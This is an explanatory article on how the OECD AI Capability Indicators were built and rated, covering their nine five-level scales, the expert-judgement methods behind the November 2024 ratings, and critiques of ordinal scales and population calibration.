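# How the OECD AI Capability Indicators are built and rated: five-level scales and expert judgement

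## What are the OECD AI Capability Indicators, and why did the OECD build them?

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are nine scales that compare what artificial intelligence (AI) can do with what people can do. Each scale covers one area of human ability, such as language or vision, and has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago up to full human equivalence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 member countries that gathers data and advises governments on economic and social policy, released the scales on 3 June 2025 as a beta, a first version open to criticism and revision. A group of experts judged which level the most advanced AI systems had reached on each scale by November 2024, and their ratings range from level 2 to level 3.

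The scales come from an education project, AI and Future of Skills, and their design reflects that origin. Stuart Elliott leads the project, which is part of the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation. It contributes to a wider programme on AI and work, which the OECD credits the German labour ministry with supporting. The project page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists two questions: which human capabilities will remain too difficult for AI and robots over the next few decades, and what education would let most people acquire them. Answering either question requires measuring machines and people on the same scales. According to the OECD, developing these scales took five years and the help of more than 50 outside AI researchers, psychologists and other specialists.

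In the OECD's usage, a capability is a basic type of thing AI can do, and an ability is a basic type of thing humans can do. The OECD sorts both into nine domains:

| Domain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing text and speech, across many languages |
| Social interaction | Perceiving social cues and responding to them appropriately |
| Problem solving | Reasoning in several steps with qualitative, quantitative and logical information |
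| Creativity | Producing things that are valuable, new and surprising |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Judging one's own reasoning, confidence and need for information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and retrieving information |
| Vision | Interpreting objects and scenes under varying conditions |
| Manipulation | Grasping, moving and assembling physical objects |
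| Robotic intelligence | Acting autonomously in a physical environment |

The domains overlap. Full social interaction requires language and problem solving, and a robot that looks after itself in someone's home needs nearly all the other capabilities in the table.

### Why benchmark scores were not enough

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems, and developers usually announce new models with tables of benchmark scores. *From PISA to AI*, the OECD project team's blog post about the release of the indicators, uses one such score as an example. OpenAI's o1 model scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers academic subjects from law to physics, which means it answered about nine in ten questions correctly. The team wrote that no one really knows whether a model with that score is ready for use throughout the economy, or which human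 abilities it can reproduce.

*Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the method chapter of the OECD's June 2025 report, makes this objection at more length. It says that existing overviews, such as Stanford University's annual AI Index, describe capabilities only by benchmark performance and do not compare them with human abilities. Non-specialists cannot interpret such results, and even AI researchers are unsure what a score implies about performance on real-world tasks. Scores also become outdated quickly because AI systems keep surpassing the tests. The OECD therefore anchored its scales in human abilities, which it regards as relatively fixed.

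That human reference point may shift a little. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, written for the same project in 2021, Hernández-Orallo pointed out that people remember fewer facts now that they can look them up, and he thought it unrealistic to test anyone without the tools they normally use. Still, human abilities change far more slowly than benchmark results, so the OECD's point mostly holds. The OECD still uses benchmarks as evidence for the ratings wherever suitable ones exist, and the scales translate the results into human terms.

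Governments had a practical use for the indicators because the European Union's AI Act mandates regular monitoring of AI capabilities. The OECD also wanted policy makers to be able to check technology leaders' claims for themselves, including predictions that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities) is close. It proposed level 5 on all the scales as a possible marker of artificial general intelligence.

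These needs led to four design aims. The indicators should be understandable, so that readers without technical training can grasp AI's strengths and limits; policy relevant, with a bearing on education, employment and the economy; comprehensive, covering all critical aspects of AI capabilities; and responsive, tracking progress through systematic updates. To be comprehensive, the indicators have to rely on expert opinion where formal tests are scarce, as in social interaction and creativity, which lack the decades of benchmarks available for language and vision.

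### A few capabilities instead of thousands of tasks

Labour economists already compared machines with workers by breaking occupations down into tasks and asking which of those tasks a technology can perform. The OECD calls this approach a major innovation in labour economics, but it chose to rate capabilities instead. A modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, too many to survey, whereas there are few basic capabilities. A single task also tends to require several skills. For example, a nurse who moves a paralysed patient has to talk, plan, watch and lift, and a new AI technique may transform one of these skills without affecting the others.

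Hernández-Orallo had also argued that success at one task is poor evidence of how a system will do at another. Computers played chess better than any human by the late 1990s, but took about twenty more years to reach human level at Go, using a completely different approach. Robots have vacuumed floors for years, but as of 2021 none could properly clear and clean a cluttered table. Employers rarely test people task by task. They look for skills and abilities, and trust that people who have them will be able to do the tasks.

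That trust may not transfer to machines. Psychologists derive their lists of human abilities largely from which skills occur together in people, and Hernández-Orallo warned in the same chapter that some skills may be grouped under one heading only because they correlate in humans. A system could have half of such an "ability" and lack the other half. He treated two abilities as separate if some system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other. The OECD's nine domains are broader than that test would allow, which makes them easier to read but leaves more unevenness hidden within each one.

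### Asking experts about test questions

The method began with a pilot in May 2016, which the OECD published the next year as *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*. Eleven experts went through questions from the Survey of Adult Skills, the OECD's test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers for people aged 16 to 65, and answered yes, no or maybe to whether AI could solve each one. They had to imagine a team with one year and up to one million US dollars to adapt existing techniques to the test. By majority, the experts judged that AI could solve 55% of the literacy questions.

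The follow-up project began with the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), which reviewed taxonomies of human skills and the tests that go with them. In that volume, Hernández-Orallo proposed a list of 14 cognitive abilities for both humans and machines, and argued that human tests cannot be used directly to measure AI. Elliott later recalled in *Project goals, constraints and next steps* that AI experts had repeatedly raised with the project team the concern that designers of human tests look for differences that matter between people, which may not be the differences that matter between machines.

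The team tried human tests anyway, asking experts to judge whether AI could answer the questions, because such tests at least contain concrete questions and come with human results for comparison. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (OECD, 2023) reports the results. In the exercises on test questions, except the pilot, each expert rated their confidence that AI could carry out the task from 0% to 100%.

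| Date | Experts | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 11 | Adult literacy, numeracy and problem solving | AI able to solve 55% of literacy questions |
| December 2021 | 11 | Adult literacy and numeracy | 80% of literacy questions, about two-thirds of numeracy questions |
| July 2022 | 12 | 13 tasks from occupational exams | Rating feasible, but experts unsure how to read the tasks |
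| September 2022 | 4 specialists in mathematical reasoning | Adult numeracy again | Overall ratings similar to those of December 2021 |
| 2022 | 12, then 33 newcomers | 20 science questions for 15-year-olds | Average confidence of 61% that AI could solve them |

The rise in AI's literacy score from 55% to 80% fitted the known progress of language software, and it put AI level with or above 90% of adults in the countries tested. In numeracy, the majority count showed AI getting worse since 2016, by 16 percentage points on questions of middling difficulty (Level 3) and by 35 on the hardest, a decline nobody believed. Five of the eleven experts had rated AI negatively on almost every numeracy question and four had rated it mostly positively, so a single vote often decided the result. The experts' average ratings in numeracy had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 35.1 points, against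 14.5 to 17.3 in literacy and science.

The two camps disagreed more about what the question meant than about AI. One pictured a separate narrow system for each type of problem, and the other a single system that could handle the whole test and similar problems outside it. The team therefore rewrote the instructions so that experts read a description of the test with nine sample questions, sketched one system that might tackle all of it, and then rated that system. The four specialists who redid the numeracy ratings understood the scope, but their ratings still varied widely (24.0 points) because they assumed different time frames. The most optimistic counted what engineers could build within a year, while the most pessimistic counted only what already existed but agreed that a year would probably be enough.

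To test the experts' ratings, the OECD checked 16 of the science questions against GPT-3.5, the large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language) behind the first ChatGPT. The model solved 12. The experts had leaned toward saying AI could solve 11 of those 12 and could not solve two of the four it failed, so they were right on 13 of the 16. The OECD concluded that experts can judge the state of the art correctly, and Elliott called the match close. But this is weak evidence, because a rater who said AI could solve every question would have been right on 12.

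The OECD also used the same exercise to decide how many experts it needed. The team approached 189 computer scientists, of whom 63 expressed interest and 33 finished the survey. Money was an important incentive. Their answers were close enough to those of the 12 regular experts that the OECD decided more experts add no value and that it would use small groups of familiar experts from then on. The newcomers were less confident in AI, by 5 points on easy questions and 11 on hard ones. The gap may mean nothing with samples this small, but it ran in the same direction at every level of difficulty. The OECD kept its preference for small groups when it built the indicators.

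Kalamova, an analyst on the team, describes how 12 experts in the occupational exercise rated AI on 13 tasks from the practical exams that certify workers, such as designing a lid for a container or giving a manicure. The experts did not always know the work, and they could not tell how far an engineer might rearrange a task to suit a machine. But when they explained their ratings, they kept naming capabilities that the task needed and AI lacked, so the team asked them to rate those capabilities directly. According to Elliott, this only partly succeeded, and one reason was that no one had described in concrete terms what the values on the scales meant. The 2025 level descriptions do this in short texts on what AI at each level can do.

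### Combining judgement with direct tests

Volume 2 also examined the evidence the experts had been citing, the results of tests run on AI systems. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* summarises three commissioned studies: a method for describing such tests to help choose among them, a review of evaluation campaigns by two national measurement institutes, and a first attempt to map language benchmarks onto human language competence. Elliott concluded that potentially thousands of measures exist and many follow rigorous protocols, but they are scattered and have no common classification. Most have no human baseline, a human result to compare with the AI result, and some of those that do rely on small samples of people.

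His solution is to use both benchmarks and expert judgement, because the scale runs from solved problems to distant ones. While a problem is far too hard for AI, nobody builds a benchmark for it, so expert judgement is the only source. Once researchers start working on the problem, benchmarks appear. These are more informative than any individual expert, though someone still has to choose among them and interpret them. After AI has solved the problem, researchers lose interest and the benchmarks lapse, so raters must rely on judgement again. The argument is persuasive for the bottom of the scale, where few would dispute what AI can do. In the middle, it leaves more to the experts than it may seem to, because experts rating numeracy had disagreed about how general a system must be, and a benchmark score does not settle that either.

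### The comparison with PISA

The project team describes its long-term goal as "a PISA for AI". PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, is the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. It began in 2000, and the 2022 round covered more than 80 countries and economies. The team believes that 25 years of comparing students across countries, combined with AI researchers' knowledge, put the OECD in a unique position to tell governments what AI can do.

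The indicators resemble PISA in how they present results. PISA sorts its science scores into six levels and describes what students at each level can do, and the indicators describe AI capabilities in five. But the two are built very differently. PISA's levels are based on students' answers to test questions, and the share of students who answer a question correctly determines its difficulty. The AI indicators have no common test. Experts wrote the levels and decided where AI stood on them, using whatever evidence was available in each domain. The blog post describes the PISA for AI as a future set of tests that the indicators help prepare for.

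### The two publications of 2025

Two OECD documents are named after the indicators. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, the overview report of 3 June 2025, is for policy makers and contains the nine scales, the ratings, a short account of the evidence behind each and a chapter on method. For details it refers readers to a technical volume "released alongside this report", but the OECD's list of publications dates the *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* to 14 November 2025, more than five months later.

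The OECD explains how the experts arrived at each scale in the 243-page technical report. It also responds there to early criticism from computer scientists and policy makers, and outlines a way to apply the indicators to the demand for skills. The report includes a draft of a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD had left out of the beta release.

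## How is a five-level scale built, and what does each level mean?

Each of the nine scales runs from level 1, which covers problems solved long ago, to level 5, which represents full human ability, with three levels in between. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, the opening chapter of the June 2025 report, calls level 1 problems "uncontroversially trivial" for current systems. The method chapter gives the way Google Search retrieves pages as an example.

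To move up a level, a system has to do something new, not just make fewer mistakes at the same job. On the creativity scale, for example, level 1 AI produces things that are valuable but derivative, like the work of a cover band or a copyist. At level 2 its products are also new, and at level 3 they are surprising as well. Levels 4 and 5 depend more on how AI creates than on what it produces. Level 4 AI explores, refines its work and adapts it to the occasion, and level 5 AI decides for itself what to make and why.

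The levels are ordered by difficulty for AI, which can differ a great deal from difficulty for people. On the manipulation scale, the typical tasks, from lowest level to highest, are moving boxes of cereal in a warehouse, putting toy blocks in a container, setting a table, unloading a dishwasher and helping a person dress. Most adults could do all five. On the problem-solving scale, planning software that outperforms any human at logistics is at level 2, while noticing what the problem is in a complicated social situation is at level 4.

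### Several dimensions in one level

Most of the scales combine several dimensions. The language scale has six: the meaning a system can grasp and express, the modalities it handles (understanding or producing text or speech), the number of languages, its access to knowledge, its reasoning and its learning. The social interaction scale has seven. Three describe the setting: whether the AI has a body, how far its social memory reaches and whether it has a distinct identity. The other four are skills in communicating, dealing with emotions, perceiving other people and solving social problems.

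Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, who wrote the OECD's problem-solving scale, chose four dimensions: the type of solution required, the range of alternatives to consider, the complexity of the expert knowledge involved, and the difficulty of turning a situation into a well-defined problem and interpreting the result. The first two separated easy problems from hard ones in the early decades of AI. Most of the remaining difficulty lies in expert knowledge and in formulating the problem, so the dimensions matter at different points on the scale.

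The language scale, by Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro, makes a good worked example because its authors meant every dimension to advance from level to level. Three of the six are easy to follow from bottom to top:

| Level | World knowledge | Learning | Languages | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; the system matches keywords | People write the rules | One | Keyword web search |
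| 2 | From a single corpus (body of text) | Retraining, sometimes with a major redesign | The best-resourced languages | Parsing sentences |
| 3 | From several corpora | Fine-tuning and post-processing | A variety, even with modest training data | Scoring essays |
| 4 | On the scale of the web | Continuous, with no significant redesign between major versions | A highly diverse set, including some with few resources | Dialogue |
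| 5 | In real time | Lifelong, without separate learning cycles | Any, learned on the fly from small datasets | Describing videos |

The learning column mostly describes how much work engineers have to do to improve a system. A level 1 program improves only when somebody writes new rules for it. At level 3, developers can fine-tune a finished system, which means training it further on selected examples. A level 5 system would keep learning while people used it, without any of this work.

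The scale also uses a single number to cover several dimensions. Each row of the table assumes that these dimensions advance together, but in real systems they advance unevenly. The LLMs of 2024 had learned from web-scale text, which looks like level 4 knowledge, but they stopped learning when their training ended. Graham and her co-authors likewise say that LLMs excel at world knowledge and struggle with reasoning and learning.

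The split is wider in problem solving. According to Forbus and Kyllonen, LLMs can take on problems stated in everyday language, which is a level 3 capability, but they are brittle, and the kinds of problems they can handle are closer to level 1. Two very different machines can also share a level. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and Sony's robot dog Aibo both count as level 2 in social interaction. GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while Aibo has a body and a rudimentary identity but is worse at social problems.

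The OECD says that a level reflects the general state of the art, and that any particular system may lack some aspects of it. This is reasonable for a summary, but readers cannot tell from the level alone how AI performs on each dimension, especially because the overview report gives no weights for combining the dimensions.

### Order without distance

Scales like these are ordinal, meaning that the levels have an order but no defined distance between them. Level 4 is harder for AI than level 3, but the descriptions don't define how much harder, or whether the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2. Averages therefore have no defined meaning. For example, a system at level 3 in two domains averages 3, as does a system at level 2 in one and level 4 in the other. If the five levels were renumbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20, which keeps their order, the first system would still average 3 but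 the second would average 6, although neither had changed.

This matters because the OECD wants to do arithmetic with the levels. *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*, another chapter of the June 2025 report, proposes rating the level each occupation requires in each domain and calculating the gap between that and AI's current level. A later working paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, uses this method across all nine domains to build an "AI Capability Gap index". The index is lower for occupations whose requirements AI is closer to meeting. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reported that the index covers roughly 900 occupations and that the gap for office and administrative workers has effectively closed.

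An ordinal scale can show whether AI has reached every level a job requires, which is a gap of zero, or falls short in a given domain. But an analyst who adds up missing levels across domains, or calls one occupation's gap twice as large as another's, has to assume a size for each step, because the level descriptions don't give one.

### Why no domain was rated 1, 4 or 5

The AI ratings of November 2024 were all 2s and 3s, a pattern the OECD warns is "an indirect consequence" of how it built the scales. They don't show that AI is about halfway to human ability across the board. The experts listed the major steps in each field and put those AI had already achieved at the lower levels and those still to come at the upper ones. With long-solved problems at level 1 and persistent difficulties at levels 4 and 5, the state of the art was almost bound to fall in between. Had the same experts drawn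 up the scales in 2010, they would presumably have put fluent writing on almost any subject near the top.

Level 5 depends on human ability and not on the date, so the judgement that AI had not reached it in any domain was a finding about the AI of 2024, right or wrong, and not just a result of how the scales were built. The lack of 4s is less informative. Comparisons between domains are also less reliable, because a 3 in vision and a 2 in manipulation may reflect how two groups of authors divided up their fields as much as any difference in progress. Comparisons over time are safer if the level descriptions don't change, because a later move from 3 to 4 in one domain would mean that AI could do something it could not do before.

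### Which humans does level 5 describe?

"Full human equivalence" does not specify which humans AI must match, and the standard varies by scale. On the creativity scale, AI at level 4 is as creative as the general population, and level 5 requires work on a par with that of world-class creators, such as an internationally bestselling autobiography. On the manipulation scale, level 5 requires the precision and efficiency of a skilled human under strict time limits. The vision scale refers to human vision without specifying whose.

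On other scales, the top level exceeds what any individual can do. Language level 5 requires picking up any language on the fly, which no adult can do, although children can learn whichever language they grow up with. Social interaction level 5 includes "unlimited" social memory, which nobody has. An adult who speaks only English would be at level 1 for number of languages and close to level 5 for tone and humour. The metacognition scale, which describes tasks instead of systems, has a much easier example for level 5. An assistant must find a computer file whose name has something to do with an eclipse and e-mail it to Jason, which is a routine kind of task for many office workers.

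The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average human performance and others with expert performance. It lists these baselines among the things to clarify, but leaves open whether to make them consistent or keep them deliberately different. Some differences may be justified, since almost everyone sees well, which makes "human vision" a usable standard, while creative achievement varies enormously. But if the baselines differ, a 5 on one scale does not mean the same as a 5 on another, so readers need to know which baseline each scale uses.

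### Calibrating levels to the world population

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter solution, which is to define each level by the share of all living people who could succeed at tasks at that level. Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the OECD's metacognition scale, also co-wrote this paper. The paper uses different scales from the OECD's. They are 18 "demand" scales from an earlier framework called ADeLe, and they rate how much attention, knowledge, reasoning and so on a question requires.

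If *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log<sub>B</sub>(p)

where the base B is the factor by which the number of successful people shrinks with each step. With a base of 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in 100,000 at level 5. Distances then have a meaning, because every step divides the number of people by the same amount.

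Nobody has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues estimated its results from five sources of questions with known human results: PISA, the school mathematics and science study TIMSS, a set of public reasoning tests called ICAR, a timed reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, a benchmark for LLMs that includes human success rates. They used only questions that were entirely text. An LLM rated each question's demands on the 18 scales. The researchers then gave LLMs the question, the share of test-takers who had answered it correctly and a description of those people, and asked them to estimate what share of the world's population would do so. The estimates had to account for age, access to schooling, forgetting after school, health and language.

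To check such estimates, the team gave the models results from a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and had them predict the result for everyone who took the test. This worked well on ICAR, where the five models' average errors were between 3 and 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for assuming that the whole group would do as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, while the unadjusted subgroup results reached about 0.83, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the predictions worse. The team also reports that errors grow with cultural distance, which is a serious weakness in a method for extrapolating to the whole world. The final step, from test-takers to humanity, has not been checked.

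The ADeLe scales assumed a base of 10 throughout. For each scale, Romero and colleagues took the questions on which that demand was the highest, or tied for the highest, and compared their assigned levels with estimated human success rates. The base came out at about 32 for volume (how much material a question involves), 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition and 5.1 for knowledge. Going up two levels therefore reduces the number of people who succeed by a factor of about 1,000 for volume, but only about 26 for knowledge. For comprehension the base was about 1, which means that questions at higher levels were hardly more difficult for people than questions at lower ones. On the scale for understanding other minds, higher levels came out as easier, probably because there were too few questions.

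The designers of these scales meant the steps to be equal. The OECD did not attempt this, so its steps are unlikely to be more regular. The step from creativity level 4 to level 5, from the general population to world-class creators, might span most of a population scale with a base of 10, on which level 5 corresponds to about 80,000 people alive today. But the OECD could not simply adopt the population method, because the method requires questions with human success rates, and text-only questions cannot calibrate manipulation, vision or robotics.

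### Where the scales place hallucination

Separate groups wrote the scales, ranging from one author for manipulation to fourteen for social interaction, and they did not always agree on how hard an ability is. The clearest example is hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to state false things as fact. Systems overcome it at level 5 of the knowledge, learning and memory scale, and the critical thinking that would prevent it is also at level 5 of the language scale. But critically evaluating one's own knowledge is already part of level 3 on the metacognition scale.

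The OECD itself points out this discrepancy, attributes it to different views of how hard the problem is to fix, and says that future versions may need to harmonise the scales. Its commentary on the language scale also names hallucination as one reason LLMs only just qualify for level 3, which suggests that the problem already counts against a system two levels below the one where it is meant to be solved.

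Because of this disagreement, eliminating hallucination could raise systems' rating on the metacognition scale but not on the knowledge scale. It would help systems reach level 3 for metacognition. It would also meet one condition of level 5 for knowledge, but systems would first have to reach level 4 by learning step by step from their interactions with the world.

### Superhuman performance and general intelligence

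The scales stop at human ability, although AI surpassed people at some things long ago. The OECD distinguishes two kinds of superhuman performance. Performance is quantitatively superhuman when AI does what people also do, but faster, more accurately or with more data. It is qualitatively superhuman when AI does something outside the scope of human abilities. Quantitatively superhuman performance is common at the bottom of the scales. The logistics planners, for example, can beat every human but are still at level 2 because someone has to state the problem for them in formal terms. Qualitatively superhuman capabilities are not on the scales yet, but the OECD says that future extensions may include them. It compares these capabilities with microscopes and power tools, which also let people exceed their natural limits, but thinks that capabilities requiring intelligent behaviour raise new questions.

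The OECD proposes level 5 on all nine scales as a marker of artificial general intelligence. It contrasts this with Google DeepMind's definition of a superhuman general intelligence as one that "outperforms 100% of humans" across all tasks, which it considers too abstract to measure in practice. The comparison is a little unfair, because DeepMind was defining superhuman intelligence and the OECD is proposing a marker for human-level intelligence. But nine described abilities give an evaluator more specific criteria than "all tasks". Separate scales can also show uneven progress, which the OECD expects to continue, with AI far ahead in some domains and behind in others.

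Level 5 on every scale is, however, a very demanding definition of artificial general intelligence. The usual definition covers only cognitive and social abilities, but the OECD's marker adds physical ones, so a system without a body could not qualify. No human being could qualify either, because a candidate would have to create like a world-class artist, solve problems across science, law and medicine, handle objects like a skilled worker and learn any language from a small dataset. That is closer to the combined abilities of humanity than to those of one person, and an AI system could fall well short of it and still do most of the work that people do.

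## How did the experts turn evidence into a rating?

The people who wrote the scales also judged where AI stood on them. According to the OECD, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the indicators, with a separate team for each domain. Elena Messina wrote the manipulation scale alone, and Christian Lebiere alone wrote the scale for knowledge, learning and memory. The other teams had two to four members, except for the large social interaction team.

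In late 2024, 25 researchers in AI, psychology and education reviewed the work. Some considered whether the whole framework was comprehensive, while others assessed single scales in their own fields. The OECD says it used their feedback to refine the work, but the method chapter does not specify which levels or ratings changed.

### Most aspects or all aspects

The experts looked for the highest level on each scale at which AI performs robustly and reliably, so an occasional impressive result should not count. The OECD words this rule in two ways in its June 2025 report. In the opening chapter, it requires a system to possess "most aspects" of the capability described at a level. In the method chapter, it says that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level, although any specific system may lack some of them.

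In practice, the experts seem to have applied the "most aspects" rule. Language got a 3 even though LLMs had gaps at that level and the OECD ranked the other kinds of language system lower. This rating doesn't fit the reading that would make the two versions compatible, in which "all" refers to AI as a whole and "most" to a single system, so that one system makes up for what another lacks.

Each rating describes the state of the art across all kinds of AI system, so no single system has all nine ratings. Judging by the OECD's comments on LLMs in the six domains that don't involve vision or robots, LLMs are at level 3 in language and knowledge, level 2 in social interaction, creativity and metacognition, and level 1 in problem solving. The official ratings are one level higher in creativity, because of a game-playing program, and in problem solving, because of planning software and similar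 tools. Readers who take the ratings as a description of ChatGPT will therefore overestimate it in those two domains, at least by the OECD's judgement.

### The evidence behind each rating

| Domain | Rating | Main evidence | Example system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks for about 20 types of task | GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of well-known systems | GPT-4o, Aibo |
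| Problem solving | 2 | Benchmarks, human tests and example systems | Logistics planners |
| Creativity | 3 | Example systems | AlphaZero |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three benchmarks, analysed question by question | GPT-4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems are designed | LLMs |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and 32 component capabilities | Vision system of a high-end autonomous vehicle |
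| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks | Factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Literature, workshops and interviews | Autonomous delivery robots |

Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead, who wrote the vision scale, came closest to surveying a whole field. According to the OECD, they sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, focusing on those that did their task fairly robustly, and analysed each against the scale. Half were at level 2, a substantial number at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The team also divided vision into 32 component capabilities, including detecting objects, locating them and analysing motion. It collected judgements of AI's level on each from its own literature review, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o. A third of the components were at level 2, and a substantial number were at levels 1 and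 3.

Level 2 was the most common result for the applications, but the rating is 3 because it is based on the highest reliable level, not the most common one. Three of the 120 applications performed at level 4, which was not enough for a rating of 4, and the OECD adds that their performance at that level was not yet reliable. It does not say how many applications would have been enough. The agreement between the two kinds of evidence is weaker support for the rating than it seems, because the same three authors gathered both and ChatGPT's answers presumably drew on much of the literature they had reviewed.

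For metacognition, Hernández-Orallo and Kexin Jiang Chen used three tests from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models. The tests cover whether a model can identify the information it needs to answer a question, tell if a fact is likely to be knowable, and reason about conflicting evidence. The authors estimated how much metacognition each question demands and compared LLMs' performance with that level. A model may fail a question because the question is hard, so they also used general benchmarks to separate metacognition from overall difficulty. They placed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3", and the official rating is 2, which fits a rule that counts only reliable performance.

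Researchers divide the language field into roughly 40 types of task, including translation and question answering. Graham and her co-authors sampled half of these types and looked at one or more major benchmarks for each. Performance on a type of task often matched one level of the scale. The OECD warns that the match can change, because researchers make these shared tests harder as AI improves. The same score on a later edition may therefore indicate a higher level.

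Other experts had much less evidence to work with. Messina found 11 benchmark tasks for manipulation, but none covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively, and few such benchmarks compare systems over time. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark, and the partial ones mainly measure how effective and varied the products are, which is relevant only to the lower levels. The creativity team therefore used examples. The social interaction team also used examples, analysing several well-known systems on all seven of its scale's dimensions. Examples are risky evidence for social interaction because people tend to think AI is responding to them socially even when it isn't, as the OECD notes. The robotics team combined a literature review with workshops and interviews to establish a consensus among researchers.

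Lebiere assessed knowledge, learning and memory by working out from the design of systems what they can store, retrieve and learn. This can settle some questions without a test. For example, a model that stops changing when its training ends cannot learn in real time, however high its scores are. But a system's design does not show how well the system does what the design allows. The OECD lists measures researchers could develop for this, such as how accurately a system generalises from what it has learned.

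Creativity fits the rating rule least well. Level 3 requires surprising products, but the OECD describes the outputs of current AI as "somewhat novel and occasionally surprising", which is hardly consistent and reliable performance at that level. Its example of a level 3 system is AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising and efficient strategies in games such as chess. AlphaZero meets the requirement for surprise, but the level 3 description also requires AI to integrate ideas across domains, and its sample tasks include arguing a point in a political debate, which AlphaZero cannot do.

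### LLMs at the threshold of language level 3

The OECD's experts placed LLMs on the border between levels 2 and 3 of the language scale because the models hallucinated and could not carry out well-formed analytical reasoning or learn dynamically. LLMs had most of the other aspects of level 3, so the experts rated them at that level.

These weaknesses are more serious under the shortened version of the level 3 description than under the full one. The full version requires "some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning", which the LLMs of 2024 could plausibly provide. The shortened version, printed next to the rating, requires "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", which is much more demanding. Neither version requires dynamic learning, which begins at level 4. A level 3 system must reliably generate "correct meanings", so hallucination is an obstacle if those meanings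 have to be true as well as clear.

LLMs had also passed level 3 in some respects. Dialogue, ChatGPT's main function, is a typical level 4 task. LLMs therefore look like a fairly secure 3 under the full description. The experts may have been counting shortcomings that belong to higher levels.

### Problem solving, where LLMs met level 3 and level 1

The problem-solving rating depends on symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules of logic. The OECD names three types: planners, which find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal; satisfiability solvers, which search for a way to meet a set of logical constraints; and model checkers, which test whether a design can ever violate its specification. The experts rated the domain at 2 because these programs reliably outperform people in narrow fields, and the rating would have been the same without LLMs.

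LLMs have the opposite strengths. Their grasp of everyday language is at level 3, but the range of problems they can handle is at about level 1, and the experts saw the same split in socially interactive agents. In its blog post about the release, the OECD puts LLMs at level 1 on this scale because they hallucinate and are brittle. The experts took the same view of the preview version of o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers.

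This is stricter than the treatment of LLMs on the language scale, where strengths on most dimensions outweighed weaknesses on others. The difference is defensible because understanding a problem is of limited use to someone who needs it solved. But the explanation of the rating cites no error rates, although Forbus and Kyllonen had identified five to ten AI benchmarks for each level. The level 2 rating for symbolic programs is also questionable. The level 1 description already includes planning and scheduling, as well as problems stated as logical constraints, which are the problems that planners and satisfiability solvers handle. Model checkers fit level 2 better because they follow how a system can move from one state to another.

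### Would other experts have given the same ratings?

The OECD acknowledges that many researchers may disagree with its judgements about the state of the art in 2024. The method chapter gives no measure of agreement between raters and no procedure for settling disputes, so it is hard to estimate how much they would disagree.

The project's earlier exercises with test questions are a reason for caution. In the OECD's 2023 volume, Baret, Révai and colleagues explain that most of these exercises used a modified Delphi method. In a standard Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, until they reach consensus. The OECD added a three-hour online meeting after the first survey so that the experts could exchange evidence. They could change their ratings afterwards, but none went back to the survey, although they had often said at the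 meeting how they would now answer.

Kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance, was generally low in these exercises. Yet the experts mostly agreed when they described in words what AI could and could not do. Baret and colleagues attribute the difference partly to unclear instructions and partly to specialisation, since an expert in language may not know about recent advances in vision. They conclude that the project could reach a general consensus in most cases, but only by considering the discussions as well as the numbers.

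The five-level scales could help with this problem. Raters choose the description that fits best instead of estimating a percentage, so raters who agree in words are more likely to agree on a level. But language and problem solving show that raters can still disagree about which parts of a description matter most when it has several.

One way to test the ratings' reliability would be to have two teams rate the same systems separately, using the same descriptions. Peer review is not a substitute, because the reviewers were commenting on work that others had already done. Two of the scales had a single author, so there was no second rater on the team. Larger teams don't guarantee reliability either. Baret and colleagues warn that experts who reach a consensus through discussion can become overconfident or fall into groupthink if the discussion is poorly managed.

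### Scoring the questions automatically

Hernández-Orallo, Chen and Kyllonen helped to write the OECD scales and also to develop ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that leaves less to the judgement of a small group. Lucy Cheke, whom the OECD thanks for reviews or advice, also contributed to ADeLe. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method as a preprint. *Nature* has since published the paper, and Romero and colleagues have tried to calibrate ADeLe's scales to the world population.

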